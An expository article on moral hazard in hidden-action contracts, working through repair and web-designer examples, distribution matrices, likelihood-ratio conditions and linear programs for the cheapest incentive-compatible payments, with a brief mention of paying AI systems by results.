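# Moral hazard in hidden-action contracts: outcome distributions, costs of actions, and AI systems whose effort is unobserved

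## What a hidden-action contract is and how moral hazard arises

A hidden-action contract is an agreement in which a principal, who wants work done, pays an agent according to results because the principal cannot see how the agent does the work. The agent chooses an action, which has a cost to him in hours, effort or materials. Later the principal observes an outcome, which depends partly on the action and partly on luck. Technically, a contract is a list of payments set by the principal, one for each possible outcome.

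Moral hazard is the agent's incentive to choose a worse action when he bears the cost of the action, the principal gets the benefit, and she cannot see which action he took. The principal and agent can be shareholders and a chief executive, a client and a lawyer, an insurer and a driver, or a landlord and a sharecropper. Economists built the standard model in the 1970s and early 1980s. Computer scientists took it up in earnest around 2019, and some now apply it to AI systems.

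### One repair, step by step

Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) illustrates the model with a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine is expected to run before it next breaks down. The following simplified version uses invented numbers. A factory owner hires a repairman. A careful repair costs him 30 in time and effort and gives the machine a 90 percent chance of running all year. A hasty repair costs him 10 and gives it a 60 percent chance. A machine that runs all year is worth 200 to the owner, and one that breaks down is worth nothing.

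The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The owner commits to a list of payments, one amount if the machine runs all year and another if it breaks down.
2. The repairer accepts or declines. If he accepts, he repairs the machine carefully or hastily, out of her sight.
3. Chance settles whether the machine lasts.
4. The owner sees the outcome and pays the amount on the list.

The commitment in step 1 matters because once the machine has run for a year, the owner has no selfish reason to pay. Rasmusen (2005) points out in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* that these models assume a court that punishes whoever breaks the contract. It also matters that the repairer acts before chance determines the outcome, because otherwise he could wait to learn that the machine would survive anyway and then skimp.

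Both parties must decide before they know the outcome, so the theory uses expected values. An expected value is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. The machine's expected value to the owner is 0.9 × 200 = 180 after a careful repair and 120 after a hasty one. Careful work therefore adds 60 in value for 20 in extra cost. If the owner could observe the repairer's work, she would pay him 30 for a careful repair and keep an expected 150.

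### What a fixed fee does

Now suppose she cannot watch him and offers a flat fee of 60, whatever happens. The repairer ends up with 30 if he is careful and 50 if he is hasty. His best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payment minus cost under the contract, is the hasty repair. Raising the fee does not help, because he collects it either way. At 600 he would gain 570 if careful and 590 if hasty, so haste still leaves him 20 better off.

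The owner can work this out too, so she will not offer 60 for a job she expects him to botch. She will offer just over 10, get a hasty repair and keep about 110. In Rasmusen's more extreme version, the wage is flat and there is no minimum level of effort, so the worker does nothing and the employer offers nothing. Nobody cheats in either example, but the owner and the repairer miss an arrangement that would have left them 40 more to divide.

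Suppose instead that the owner pays 70 if the machine runs all year and nothing if it breaks down. A careful repair now earns the repairer an expected 63, or 33 after his costs, while a hasty one earns him 42, or 32 after costs. Careful work is now his best response, though only by 1, and the owner keeps 180 − 63 = 117, which is more than 110 but well below 150.

The contract relies on effort changing the odds of a breakdown, and it does not reveal whether a particular repair was careful. One careful repair in ten fails anyway. If half of a hundred machines are repaired carefully and half hastily, about 25 will break down, 20 after hasty work and 5 after careful work. An owner who treated every breakdown as proof of skimping would be wrong one time in five. She would be wrong more often if she treated a running machine as proof of care, since 30 of the 75 machines still running had a hasty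 repair.

Hidden effort causes no difficulty when luck does not affect output. Rasmusen works through a case in which output depends on effort alone. The employer cannot see the effort, but she can infer it from the output, pay only for the output that proper effort produces, and get exactly what she wants.

A visible action can still count as hidden. *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, notes that such an action may be hard to describe in advance or impossible for a court to verify afterwards. Payments cannot depend on it in those cases either. The outcomes on the list must also be things that a third party can check. In Rasmusen's example, a client promises a barber 50 dollars for an especially good haircut and 10 otherwise, which no court could enforce.

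Moral hazard also requires a conflict of interest. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the same prize, illustrates this with car insurance. If drivers took the same care whether or not they were insured, insurers could cover every loss in full, without a deductible. Similarly, a repairer who takes pride in his work and would do it properly for any fee poses no moral hazard, even if the owner can't see what he does.

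### Why hiddenness alone is not enough

In the standard model, hidden effort, luck and selfishness don't have to leave anyone worse off, and the repair example shows why. Under the 70-or-nothing contract, the repairer ends up with 33 more than his costs. The owner would like some of that back, but she can't get it just by cutting the bonus, because below about 67 the hasty repair becomes his best response again.

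His choice depends on the gap between the two payments. Suppose she could pay him 40 if the machine runs and collect 30 from him if it breaks down. The gap is still 70. Careful work would leave him 3 and hasty work 2, so he would still be careful, and she would keep 147 of the 150 that she could get by watching him. But the rule that payments cannot fall below zero prevents this contract. Economists call that rule limited liability, meaning that the agent never pays the principal. It is a fair description of most jobs, since employers can withhold a bonus but can rarely bill staff after a bad year.

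Without the rule, the principal can sell the project to the agent, who pays her a fixed sum up front and keeps everything the work earns. He bears the full cost of his action and gets the full benefit, so he picks the action with the largest surplus, and she sets the price to take nearly all of that surplus. The Nobel committee calls this a franchise contract, and Rasmusen calls it selling the store. It solves moral hazard completely, provided that the agent has the money and is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about expected value.

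Real agents often lack the money to buy out the principal, the willingness to carry the risk, or both. Rasmusen gives the example of a Broadway producer who could buy out his investors and keep the profits, but may not have the cash or want the risk, which is why he went to investors. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, observe that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. They treat limited liability, or alternatively risk aversion, as the second crucial feature of the model besides the hidden action. If neither applies to the agent, the principal can largely solve the incentive problem by selling the agent the project.

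The two assumptions cost the principal money in different ways. Under limited liability, she overpays after good outcomes because she cannot charge the agent for bad ones. If the agent is risk-averse, she has to compensate him for bearing risk when his pay depends on luck, because he would prefer a certain 50 to a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Holmström's 1979 paper assumes a risk-averse agent because the problem would be avoidable with a risk-neutral one. Much of the computer science literature instead assumes risk-neutral agents who cannot pay the principal.

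Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which hidden effort costs the principal nothing. Two have come up already, outcomes without luck and a risk-neutral agent. In the third, some outcome can occur only if the agent has slacked. Rasmusen's producer is an example. His show loses 100 or earns 500 if he is honest, and loses 100 or earns 100 if he embezzles. Revenue of 100 therefore proves theft, so the investors can punish him severely in that case and pay a flat wage in every other. An honest producer then carries no risk. But the punishment has to be heavy enough to deter theft, so a floor on payments can rule out this solution too. Many jobs also have no outcome that proves slacking. The repair job is one of them, because the machine can break down after either kind of work.

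### Hidden actions and hidden types

Moral hazard is easy to confuse with adverse selection, in which the agent knows something about himself that the principal does not know when they sign the contract. If some repairers are incompetent and know it, the owner has to worry about whom she is hiring as well as how hard he will try, and even a well-designed payment for effort will not make an incompetent repairer competent.

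Under moral hazard, the parties start out equally informed, and the agent gains private information only after signing, when he acts. Under adverse selection, the private information exists before the contract. In Rasmusen's job example, an employer who knows a worker's ability but not his effort faces moral hazard, while an employer who doesn't know the worker's ability, though the worker does, faces adverse selection. In his insurance examples, drinking and smoking fall under moral hazard, and an existing HIV infection falls under adverse selection. When the agent learns something relevant after signing but before acting, some economists call it moral hazard and others call it adverse selection.

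Equal information at the start is a strong assumption. In Holmström's lecture, the principal knows the agent's preferences and agrees with him about how likely each outcome is after each action. That is how the factory owner could work out that 70 was enough and 60 was not, and so predict what the repairer would do without seeing it. If she had not known the 90 and 60 percent probabilities, she would have had to guess.

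Actual contracts usually involve both problems, which makes evidence hard to interpret. A bonus for machines that keep running gives every repairer a reason to take care, but it also attracts repairers who are good at the job. If breakdowns fall after the owner introduces the bonus, she does not know how much of the fall comes from effort. The Nobel committee raises the same difficulty about field data, where people on different contracts may behave differently because of other differences between them.

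### Where the model came from

The term "moral hazard" is older than the theory and was originally pejorative. McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, traces it to the nineteenth-century insurance trade. "Hazard" came from Old French, where it meant a game of chance. Insurers used "moral hazard" for the danger that a policyholder would burn down his own property or take less care to prevent a fire. They sometimes blamed his bad character and sometimes the temptation created by the policy, and they seldom distinguished between the two.

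Economists inherited the confusion over whether "moral hazard" implies a moral judgment. Frank Knight used the term in 1921, and Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care made it a research topic. Mark Pauly objected in 1968 that a patient who sees the doctor more often once he is insured is responding to a lower price, and that morality has little to do with it. Arrow replied that conduct can be both rational and immoral, and gave the example of Judas, who profited from his betrayal. Contract theorists now largely follow Pauly and use the term to describe an incentive, without judging the person who has it.

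The first formal treatments, around 1970, mostly covered special cases. James Mirrlees supplied the general form in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (written in 1975, published in 1999). Earlier writers had described the outcome as a function of effort and a random state of the world. Mirrlees's most useful step was to drop the state of the world and let the agent choose directly among probability distributions over outcomes. In the repair example, this means leaving out worn bearings and power surges and stating only that care gives 90–10 and haste gives 60–40. Later theory, including the table of probabilities that now defines a hidden-action problem, rests on this description.

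Holmström built on it in 1979 and proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. Steven Shavell independently published a closely related result the same year. Economists usually solved these problems by replacing the agent's whole choice with a calculus condition, that a small change in effort should not make the agent better off, but Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut can give wrong answers. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided the shortcut by taking one action at a time and looking for the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose it. Each step is then a well-behaved optimisation problem, as long as the agent's utility separates into a part for money and a part for effort. Mirrlees shared the Nobel prize in 1996. Holmström and Oliver Hart shared it in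 2016, Hart mainly for work on who should hold the right to decide when a contract cannot spell everything out.

Computer scientists took up contracts after two decades of work on auctions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a history of the wider field, traces the computational branch to combinatorial agency, a model in which a principal has to motivate a team. In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues returned to the single agent and asked how much a principal loses by offering a fixed percentage of the proceeds instead of the best possible contract. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, one of the opening examples Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give of an agent is an AI system that writes a marketing campaign for a brand. Providers currently charge for such work by the amount of text or by subscription, and the three researchers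 ask whether the brand should instead pay based on profit or audience engagement.

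## Describing a job by a distribution matrix and a cost vector

The repair job came down to a few probabilities, costs and rewards. Economists can describe any hidden-action job with a finite list of actions in the same way. It takes four steps:

1. List the agent's actions, numbered 1 to n in order of cost. Include turning the job down, which costs nothing.
2. List the outcomes that the principal can observe, numbered 1 to m from worst to best.
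3. For each action, write down the probability of every outcome. These probabilities form one row of the distribution matrix F, so F_ij is the probability of outcome j after action i, and each row adds up to 1.
4. Write down what each action costs the agent, c_1 to c_n, and what each outcome is worth to the principal, r_1 to r_m.

Assuming that a machine nobody repairs is sure to break down, the repair job looks like this:

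| | breaks down | runs all year | cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *reward* | 0 | 200 | |
| decline the job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hasty repair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| careful repair | 0.1 | 0.9 | 30 |

Notation varies. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) gives each action a column of F instead of a row, and other papers call the matrix p or q.

A contract adds one more list, the payments t_1 to t_m, none of them negative. Everything else follows by averaging, with the probabilities in a row as weights:

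- The expected reward of action i is R_i = Σ_j F_ij r_j.
- The expected payment for action i is T_i = Σ_j F_ij t_j.
- The surplus from action i is W_i = R_i − c_i.
- The agent's expected utility is T_i − c_i.
- The principal's expected utility is R_i − T_i.

The two utilities add up to the surplus W_i because the agent receives whatever the principal pays. Payments therefore affect the surplus only through the agent's choice of action. He chooses the incentive-compatible action, which is the one with the highest T_i − c_i.

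If refusing the job is listed as a zero-cost action, the model needs no separate condition that the agent must want the job. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes this as a common approach. Since payments cannot be negative, the zero-cost action leaves the agent with at least zero, and so does any action he prefers to it. However, the model then treats an agent who declines the job the same as one who signs and does nothing, so both collect whatever the contract pays for the outcome that doing nothing produces.

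### Three actions and three outcomes

Dütting and colleagues explain the model with a slightly larger, abstract example. It could describe a freelance web designer who can turn a job down (action 1), do ordinary work (action 2) or do thorough work (action 3). The client then gets no website, a modest success or a hit.

| | outcome 1 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *reward* | 0 | 1 | 7 | |
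| action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

Ordinary work brings in 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 7 = 4 on average, and thorough work brings in 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 7 = 6, so R = (0, 4, 6). Subtracting the costs gives W = (0, 3, 4). Thorough work gives the largest surplus, 4, which is the first best.

Suppose the client offers the payments t = (0, 1, 3).

| | R_i | T_i | agent gets T_i − c_i | principal gets R_i − T_i |
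|---|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| action 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| action 3 | 6 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 10/3 |

The designer does ordinary work, which leaves the client with 2, although thorough work would have left her with 10/3. Thorough work turns a modest success into a hit one time in three. A hit pays him only 2 more, so the extra effort earns him 2/3 on average and costs him 1. The two payments would have to differ by at least 3 for him to choose thorough work. A contract can therefore pay more for every better result and still lead the designer to choose the action that is worse for the client.

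### Ties and mixtures

When the payments differ by exactly 3, the designer is indifferent between ordinary and thorough work. Under (0, 0, 3), both leave him 1/2, while the client gets 2.5 from ordinary work and 3.5 from thorough work. By convention, he picks the action she prefers, which here is thorough work.

The principal can get almost the same payoff without relying on ties. Paying 3.03 for a hit instead of 3 makes thorough work strictly better for the agent and costs her an extra 0.025 in expectation. If ties went against her, the model would have no best contract, because 3 would fail and any payment above 3 could be replaced by a slightly smaller one that still worked. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) replaces the convention that ties go her way with a recommended action written into the contract, which the agent follows as long as no other action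 leaves him better off.

The convention is less harmless if agents are a little careless. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* defines an action as ε-incentive compatible if the agent loses at most ε by choosing it over his best one. Under (0, 1, 3), thorough work leaves the designer 1/3 worse off than his best action, so he might still do it if he ignores differences of that size. But under (0, 0, 3.03), ordinary work leaves him only 0.01 worse off, and the client loses about 1 if he chooses it. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* studies contracts for agents of this kind.

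An agent can also randomise. If the designer tosses a coin between declining and thorough work, his expected cost is 1 and his row is (1/2, 1/12, 5/12), the average of the two rows. The list of actions can leave out mixtures, because his expected utility from a mixture is an average of his expected utilities from the actions in it and can't exceed the best of them. Mixtures are still useful for comparison. Ordinary work costs the same as this coin toss and brings in 4 instead of 3. The same kind of comparison determines whether any contract can induce an action.

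### When better outcomes point to harder work

Nothing so far requires harder work to give better results. Economists often add conditions on F that do.

A mild one is first-order stochastic dominance. For every outcome j, a costlier action must make outcome j or better at least as likely as a cheaper action does. In the designer's table, the probability of at least a modest success goes 0, 1, 1 as costs rise, and the probability of a hit goes 0, 1/2, 5/6. Neither falls, so the condition holds. Holmström (2016), in the first part of his *Lecture Slides* for an MIT course, gives an equivalent definition in which the dominant row has at least as high an expected value on any scale that never falls as outcomes improve. Payments that never fall as outcomes improve are such a scale, so under them a costlier action brings at least as much expected pay.

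The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) is stricter. It requires that, for any two actions, the ratio of an outcome's probability under the costlier action to its probability under the less costly one never falls as outcomes improve. For thorough and ordinary work, the ratio rises from 1/3 for a modest success to 5/3 for a hit, as the condition requires. Outcome 1 has no ratio because neither action produces it. To avoid dividing by zero, the condition can be written as F_hj × F_il ≥ F_hl × F_ij for a costlier action h, a less costly action i and outcomes l < j. Dean (2017), in *G5212*, a game theory course, gives an example without zeros, in which the rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

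Holmström's slides also contain a pair of rows that meets the first condition but not the second. The lower-cost action has the row (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and the higher-cost action has (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The higher-cost action moves every result up one place, so stochastic dominance holds. But outcome 3 can come only from the lower-cost action, and outcome 2 only from the higher-cost one. A principal who wants to reward effort therefore has reason to pay more for outcome 2 than for outcome 3, although outcome 3 is better.

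The concavity condition on distribution functions amounts to diminishing returns to effort. If an action's cost lies between the costs of two others, the action must stochastically dominate the mixture of those two that has the same average cost. In the designer's table, ordinary work must therefore dominate a coin toss between declining and thorough work. It does, because the probability of at least a modest success is 1 for ordinary work and 1/2 for the coin toss, and the probability of a hit is 1/2 for ordinary work and 5/12 for the coin toss. Economists usually call this the convexity condition, because the cumulative probabilities, added from the worst outcome upwards, are convex in the cost of the action.

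An example from Dütting and colleagues in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* satisfies MLRP but not the concavity condition:

| | | | | | | | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *reward* | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | |
| action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |

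Each row is the row above it shifted one step to the right. Each shift raises the cost by 1, except the last, which raises it by only 0.2. An agent who took action 2 one time in six and action 4 otherwise would incur an average cost of 2, the same as for action 3, but would reach the best outcome about 21 percent of the time, which action 3 never does. Action 4 is overwork because it adds 0.1 to the expected reward and 0.2 to the cost. The optimal contract induces action 3 by paying about 3.93 for the fourth outcome, 2.04 for the fifth and nothing for the best.

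When both MLRP and the concavity condition hold, the principal can ignore the possibility that the agent will choose a costlier action than the one she wants. Dean's lecture contains a short proof. Suppose she sets the best payments for inducing a particular action while ignoring every costlier one. MLRP ensures that these payments never fall as outcomes improve, and they leave the agent indifferent between the intended action and some cheaper one. If he preferred a costlier action to the intended one, he would also prefer the mixture of the costlier and cheaper actions that costs the same as the intended action. But the intended action dominates that mixture, so he can't prefer the mixture under these payments. Without further conditions, Grossman and Hart could establish much less, roughly that neither the agent's pay nor the amount the principal keeps can fall at every step as outcomes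 improve.

The calculus shortcut that Mirrlees had shown to be unreliable is valid when the same two conditions hold, as Rogerson (1985) proved in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*. But Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the convexity assumption unsatisfactory and noted that the conditions do not work when the principal observes more than one relevant statistic. LiCalzi and Spaeter, in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, knew of only one nontrivial example in the literature that met both conditions, and added two families. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* describes MLRP as a very strong assumption that many practical settings violate.

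The shortcut may be safer than these conditions suggest. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) proves that it works broadly as long as the agent's alternative to the job is good enough. A principal with a finite table can compute payments without these conditions, and needs them only to predict the shape of those payments in advance.

### Deciding what goes in the table

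Suppose the client records only whether a website appeared. Outcomes 2 and 3 then merge, and ordinary and thorough work have the same row, (0, 1). No contract can now induce thorough work, because thorough work earns the designer the same as ordinary work and costs him more. The merged record is what Holmström's slides call a garbling of the full one, meaning that someone could produce it from the full record, by merging or randomly relabelling entries, without knowing what the designer did. A garbled record is never more useful than the original.

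Dividing outcomes more finely helps only when the split depends on the action. If the client also notes whether a hit came on an odd or an even date, each probability of a hit is halved, and the ratio between thorough and ordinary work stays at 5/3 for both kinds of date. Paying by the date would only add noise. Noting complaints from visitors would help if thorough work led to fewer of them. Each extra outcome also requires another probability for every action. Since each row adds up to 1, a table with 10 actions and 100 outcomes needs 990 probabilities, which the principal may have to estimate from data.

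An outcome can also carry information that its reward does not. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* identifies each outcome with its reward, which is convenient but can lose that information. In one example from *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, four of the five outcomes are worth nothing to the principal. One of those four occurs a quarter of the time under each of the three free actions and never under the costly action, so it proves that the agent did not take the costly action. A principal who looked only at her revenue could not distinguish it from the other three.

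The rewards do not enter the agent's calculation. If a hit were worth 70 to the client instead of 7, a designer facing (0, 1, 3) would still do ordinary work. Rewards determine which action the principal wants, and F and c determine what she must pay to get it. The second part of Holmström's *Lecture Slides* (2016) makes the same point for a risk-neutral principal, who bases payments on the outcome because it signals effort, not because it is her profit.

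Leaving an action out of the matrix can be expensive for the client. Suppose the designer has a gimmick she hasn't thought of, which costs him 1/4, produces a hit one time in three and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Under the contract (0, 0, 3), the gimmick earns him 3/4 after costs, against 1/2 for thorough work, so he uses it. The client expected 3.5 but gets 7/3 − 1 = 4/3 on average. Under (0, 1, 3), he would have done ordinary work, which earns him 1 after costs, against 3/4 for the gimmick.

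Holmström gives a more realistic example, in which a salesman earns a bonus for meeting a monthly sales quota. This may be the best contract if he chooses his effort once, at the start of the month. In practice he chooses again every day, working hard near the end of the month if he is close to the quota and slacking off once he has reached it or fallen too far behind. A modeller who lists only "low effort" and "high effort" leaves out most of what the salesman will actually do. A longer list of actions can lead to a simpler contract, because the principal has to give up payment rules with jumps that the agent could exploit.

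The costs are in the same units as the payments, so a cost of 2 means that the agent would do the work for 2 but not for less. They should include what he gives up elsewhere. If the designer could earn 1 from another client in the same time, his costs become 0, 2 and 3.

A positive cost doesn't imply that people dislike work. Holmström notes that an agent may enjoy working up to some point, and that the usual problem arises once the principal wants more than that. He complains that too many papers dismiss these models for assuming that agents dislike work.

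A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between spending effort and spending cash, since he ends up with T_i − c_i either way. The difference can matter to a risk-averse agent. The usual model subtracts the cost of effort from the utility of his pay, u(t) − c. If a repairer buys better parts with his own money, the cost is subtracted from the pay itself, u(t − c), and being poorer may change how much he minds the risk of losing a bonus. *The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money* (Fagart and Fluet, 2012) derives separate conditions under which the calculus shortcut works in that case.

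## Finding which actions can be induced and the cheapest payments that induce them

Once the client has written down F and c, she still has to choose the payments. The contract (0, 1, 3) led the web designer to do ordinary work and (0, 0, 3) led him to do thorough work, but she could not determine by trying contracts one at a time whether a cheaper one would also induce thorough work, or whether there are actions that no contract can induce. Linear programming answers both questions. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. The agent here is risk-neutral, and payments cannot be negative.

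### The cheapest payments for one action

Suppose the principal has settled on action i. She looks for payments t_1 to t_m that

- minimise Σ_j F_ij t_j
- subject to Σ_j F_ij t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j F_kj t_j − c_k for every other action k
- and t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The sum in the top line is T_i, the expected payment if the agent takes action i. The principal's reward does not appear because fixing the action also fixes R_i. The inequality with c_i and c_k is the incentive compatibility constraint, and there are n − 1 of these, one for each alternative action. The condition t_j ≥ 0 is limited liability. A further condition, T_i ≥ c_i, is needed to make the agent willing to take the job only if the table has no zero-cost action.

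For thorough work, the client can set t_1 = 0 straight away, since only a designer who declines would ever collect it. Two inequalities remain:

- thorough work must beat declining: t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 − 2 ≥ 0
- thorough work must beat ordinary work: t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 − 2 ≥ t_2/2 + t_3/2 − 1, which simplifies to t_3 ≥ t_2 + 3.

Any payment for a modest success adds to the client's expected cost and also requires her to raise the payment for a hit by the same amount. The cheapest payments are therefore t_2 = 0 and t_3 = 3, and the expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The condition against declining holds with 0.5 to spare.

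### Checking that nothing cheaper works

With two unknowns, the client can see the answer by inspection. With a hundred, she would want proof that she has not missed a cheaper contract, and the inequalities themselves supply it. Multiply the inequality for each alternative k by some weight λ_k ≥ 0 and add them all up:

Σ_j t_j Σ_k λ_k (F_ij − F_kj) ≥ Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k)

The left side is a weighted sum of the payments, and so is T_i, in which t_j has the weight F_ij. If no payment has a larger weight on the left side than it has in T_i, the left side cannot exceed T_i, because payments are never negative. Any contract that induces action i then costs at least Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k). Looking for the weights that give the highest such bound is itself a linear program, called the dual:

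- maximise Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k)
- subject to Σ_k λ_k (F_ij − F_kj) ≤ F_ij for every outcome j
- and λ_k ≥ 0 for every other action k.

By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the highest bound equals the cheapest payment whenever some contract induces the action at all.

For thorough work, the dual maximises 2λ_1 + λ_2, where λ_1 is the weight for declining and λ_2 is the weight for ordinary work. The weights must satisfy 5λ_1/6 + λ_2/3 ≤ 5/6 for a hit and λ_1/6 − λ_2/3 ≤ 1/6 for a modest success. Both conditions hold when λ_1 = 0 and λ_2 = 2.5, so no contract can induce thorough work for less than 2.5, which is what (0, 0, 3) costs.

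The weights also show which of the designer's alternatives raise the expected payment. With λ_2 = 2.5, every extra 0.1 in the cost gap between thorough and ordinary work adds 0.25 to the expected payment. If thorough work cost the designer 2.1, the client would have to pay 3.3 for a hit, or 2.75 on average. Declining has a weight of zero because the designer already strictly prefers thorough work to declining. The client could therefore pay less by finding better ways to tell thorough work from ordinary work, but making the job slightly more attractive relative to declining would save her nothing.

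### From one action to the best contract

The principal cannot find the best contract with a single program of this kind, because the incentive inequalities change with the action she has in mind. The usual procedure, which economists credit to Grossman and Hart, runs through the actions in turn:

1. For each action i, solve the minimum-payment program. If no payments satisfy the inequalities, cross the action out.
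2. For each remaining action, compute R_i − T_i, using the cheapest payments just found.
3. Pick the action with the largest R_i − T_i and offer its payments.

For the designer's table it gives:

| | cheapest payments | T_i | principal gets R_i − T_i | agent gets T_i − c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decline | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ordinary work | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| thorough work | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

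The client offers (0, 0, 3), as Dütting and colleagues find in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*. The payments for ordinary work are not unique, since (0, 0, 2) also induces it at the same cost.

The procedure is consistent with the convention that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. If the winning contract left him indifferent between the intended action and one she preferred, that other action would have ranked higher when she compared the candidates.

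Linear programming also limits how many outcomes the contract needs to pay for. If a linear program with m nonnegative unknowns has an optimal solution, it has one at which at least m inequalities hold with equality. Only n − 1 of the inequalities concern incentives. The rest have the form t_j ≥ 0, so at this solution at least m − n + 1 payments are zero and at most n − 1 are positive. With 10 actions and 100 outcomes, the principal never needs to pay for more than 9 of the outcomes.

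The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the table. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* leaves open whether a strongly polynomial method exists, one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on n and m, not on the number of digits in the entries. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* repeats the question in 2026. The question is only of theoretical interest for ordinary tables, but the procedure becomes impractical when the table is enormous. For example, an agent who can carry out any subset of 30 tasks has more than a billion actions, and the procedure would have to solve a linear program for each one.

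Grossman and Hart showed that the procedure has the same steps if the agent is risk-averse, but each step becomes a convex program instead of a linear one.

### Actions that no contract can induce

Take a job with two outcomes, failure and success, and three ways of doing it:

| | failure | success | cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| diligent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| half-hearted | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |

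No payments will make the agent choose half-hearted work, because tossing a coin between idleness and diligence would succeed just as often and cost him 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. The inequalities show the same result. Half-hearted work must be at least as good for him as idleness, so (t_1 + t_2)/2 − 0.6 ≥ t_1, and at least as good as diligence, so (t_1 + t_2)/2 − 0.6 ≥ t_2 − 1. Adding the two gives −1.2 ≥ −1, which is false whatever the payments are.

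If half-hearted work cost 0.4, the same inequalities would require t_2 to exceed t_1 by at least 0.8 and at most 1.2. The contract (0, 0.8) would induce half-hearted work for an expected payment of 0.4. If it cost 0.5, the gap would have to be exactly 1, and the agent would be indifferent between all three actions. No small adjustment to the payments could make him strictly prefer half-hearted work. This wouldn't harm the principal, because her payoff from half-hearted work would be the average of her payoffs from the other two actions, so at least one of them would be as good for her.

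*Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991) gives the general test. An action i cannot be induced if and only if some mixture of the other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower average cost. In symbols, there are weights γ_k ≥ 0 on the other actions, summing to 1, such that Σ_k γ_k F_kj = F_ij for every outcome j and Σ_k γ_k c_k < c_i.

The coin-toss argument proves one direction of the claim. The mixture gives the agent the same expected pay as action i under every contract but costs him less, so he must prefer at least one action in it to i.

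The other half says that if no such mixture exists, suitable payments do, and proving this requires duality. If we replace the sum to be minimised with the constant 0, the program only tests whether any payments satisfy the inequalities. Its dual is to maximise Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k) over weights λ_k ≥ 0, subject to Σ_k λ_k (F_ij − F_kj) ≤ 0 for every outcome j. Setting all the weights to zero is always allowed and gives 0. If any allowed weights give more than 0, doubling them repeatedly keeps them allowed and increases the value without limit, so the maximum is either 0 or infinite. By duality, suitable payments exist when it is 0 and do not exist when it is infinite.

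It remains to show that an infinite maximum requires a cheaper mixture. Dividing any allowed weights with a positive value by their sum gives a mixture γ. This mixture costs less than c_i because the value is positive, and the constraints ensure that it produces every outcome at least as often as action i does. Since the probabilities of each distribution add up to 1, the mixture cannot produce one outcome more often than action i without producing another less often, so the two distributions are identical.

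Hermalin and Katz were mainly interested in what happens when the parties can renegotiate the contract. Edlin and Hermalin's *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation* (2001) corrected an error in the article, but the error was in the proof of a different proposition and does not affect the test.

Limited liability does not affect which actions pass the test. Adding the same amount to every payment leaves the agent's comparisons between actions unchanged, so a contract with negative payments can always be shifted up until none is negative. Limited liability affects only how much the principal must pay to induce an action. An action with the largest surplus always passes the test. If a mixture of other actions produced the same distribution of outcomes at lower cost, its average surplus would be larger, so some action in it would have a larger surplus than the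 supposed best, which is impossible.

In practice, the test rarely rules out an action unless the principal records very little. For example, thorough work fails if the client records only whether a website appeared. An action fails only when there is an exact match, so a small difference in outcome probabilities is enough for it to pass. Suppose half-hearted work, at a cost of 0.6, had a 1 percent chance of some odd result that the other two actions never produce. Paying 60 only for that result would induce half-hearted work. For most real tables, it is therefore more useful to ask how much an action costs to induce than whether it can be induced.

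### What limited liability costs the principal

The first best in the designer's job is 4, from thorough work, and the client ends up with 3.5. The other 0.5 is the designer's rent, the part of his expected pay beyond the cost of the work. The client cannot reduce this rent by lowering the payment for a hit, because he would switch to ordinary work. Under (0, 0, 3), ordinary work would bring him an expected 1.5 at a cost of 1, so thorough work must leave him at least 0.5 after its cost.

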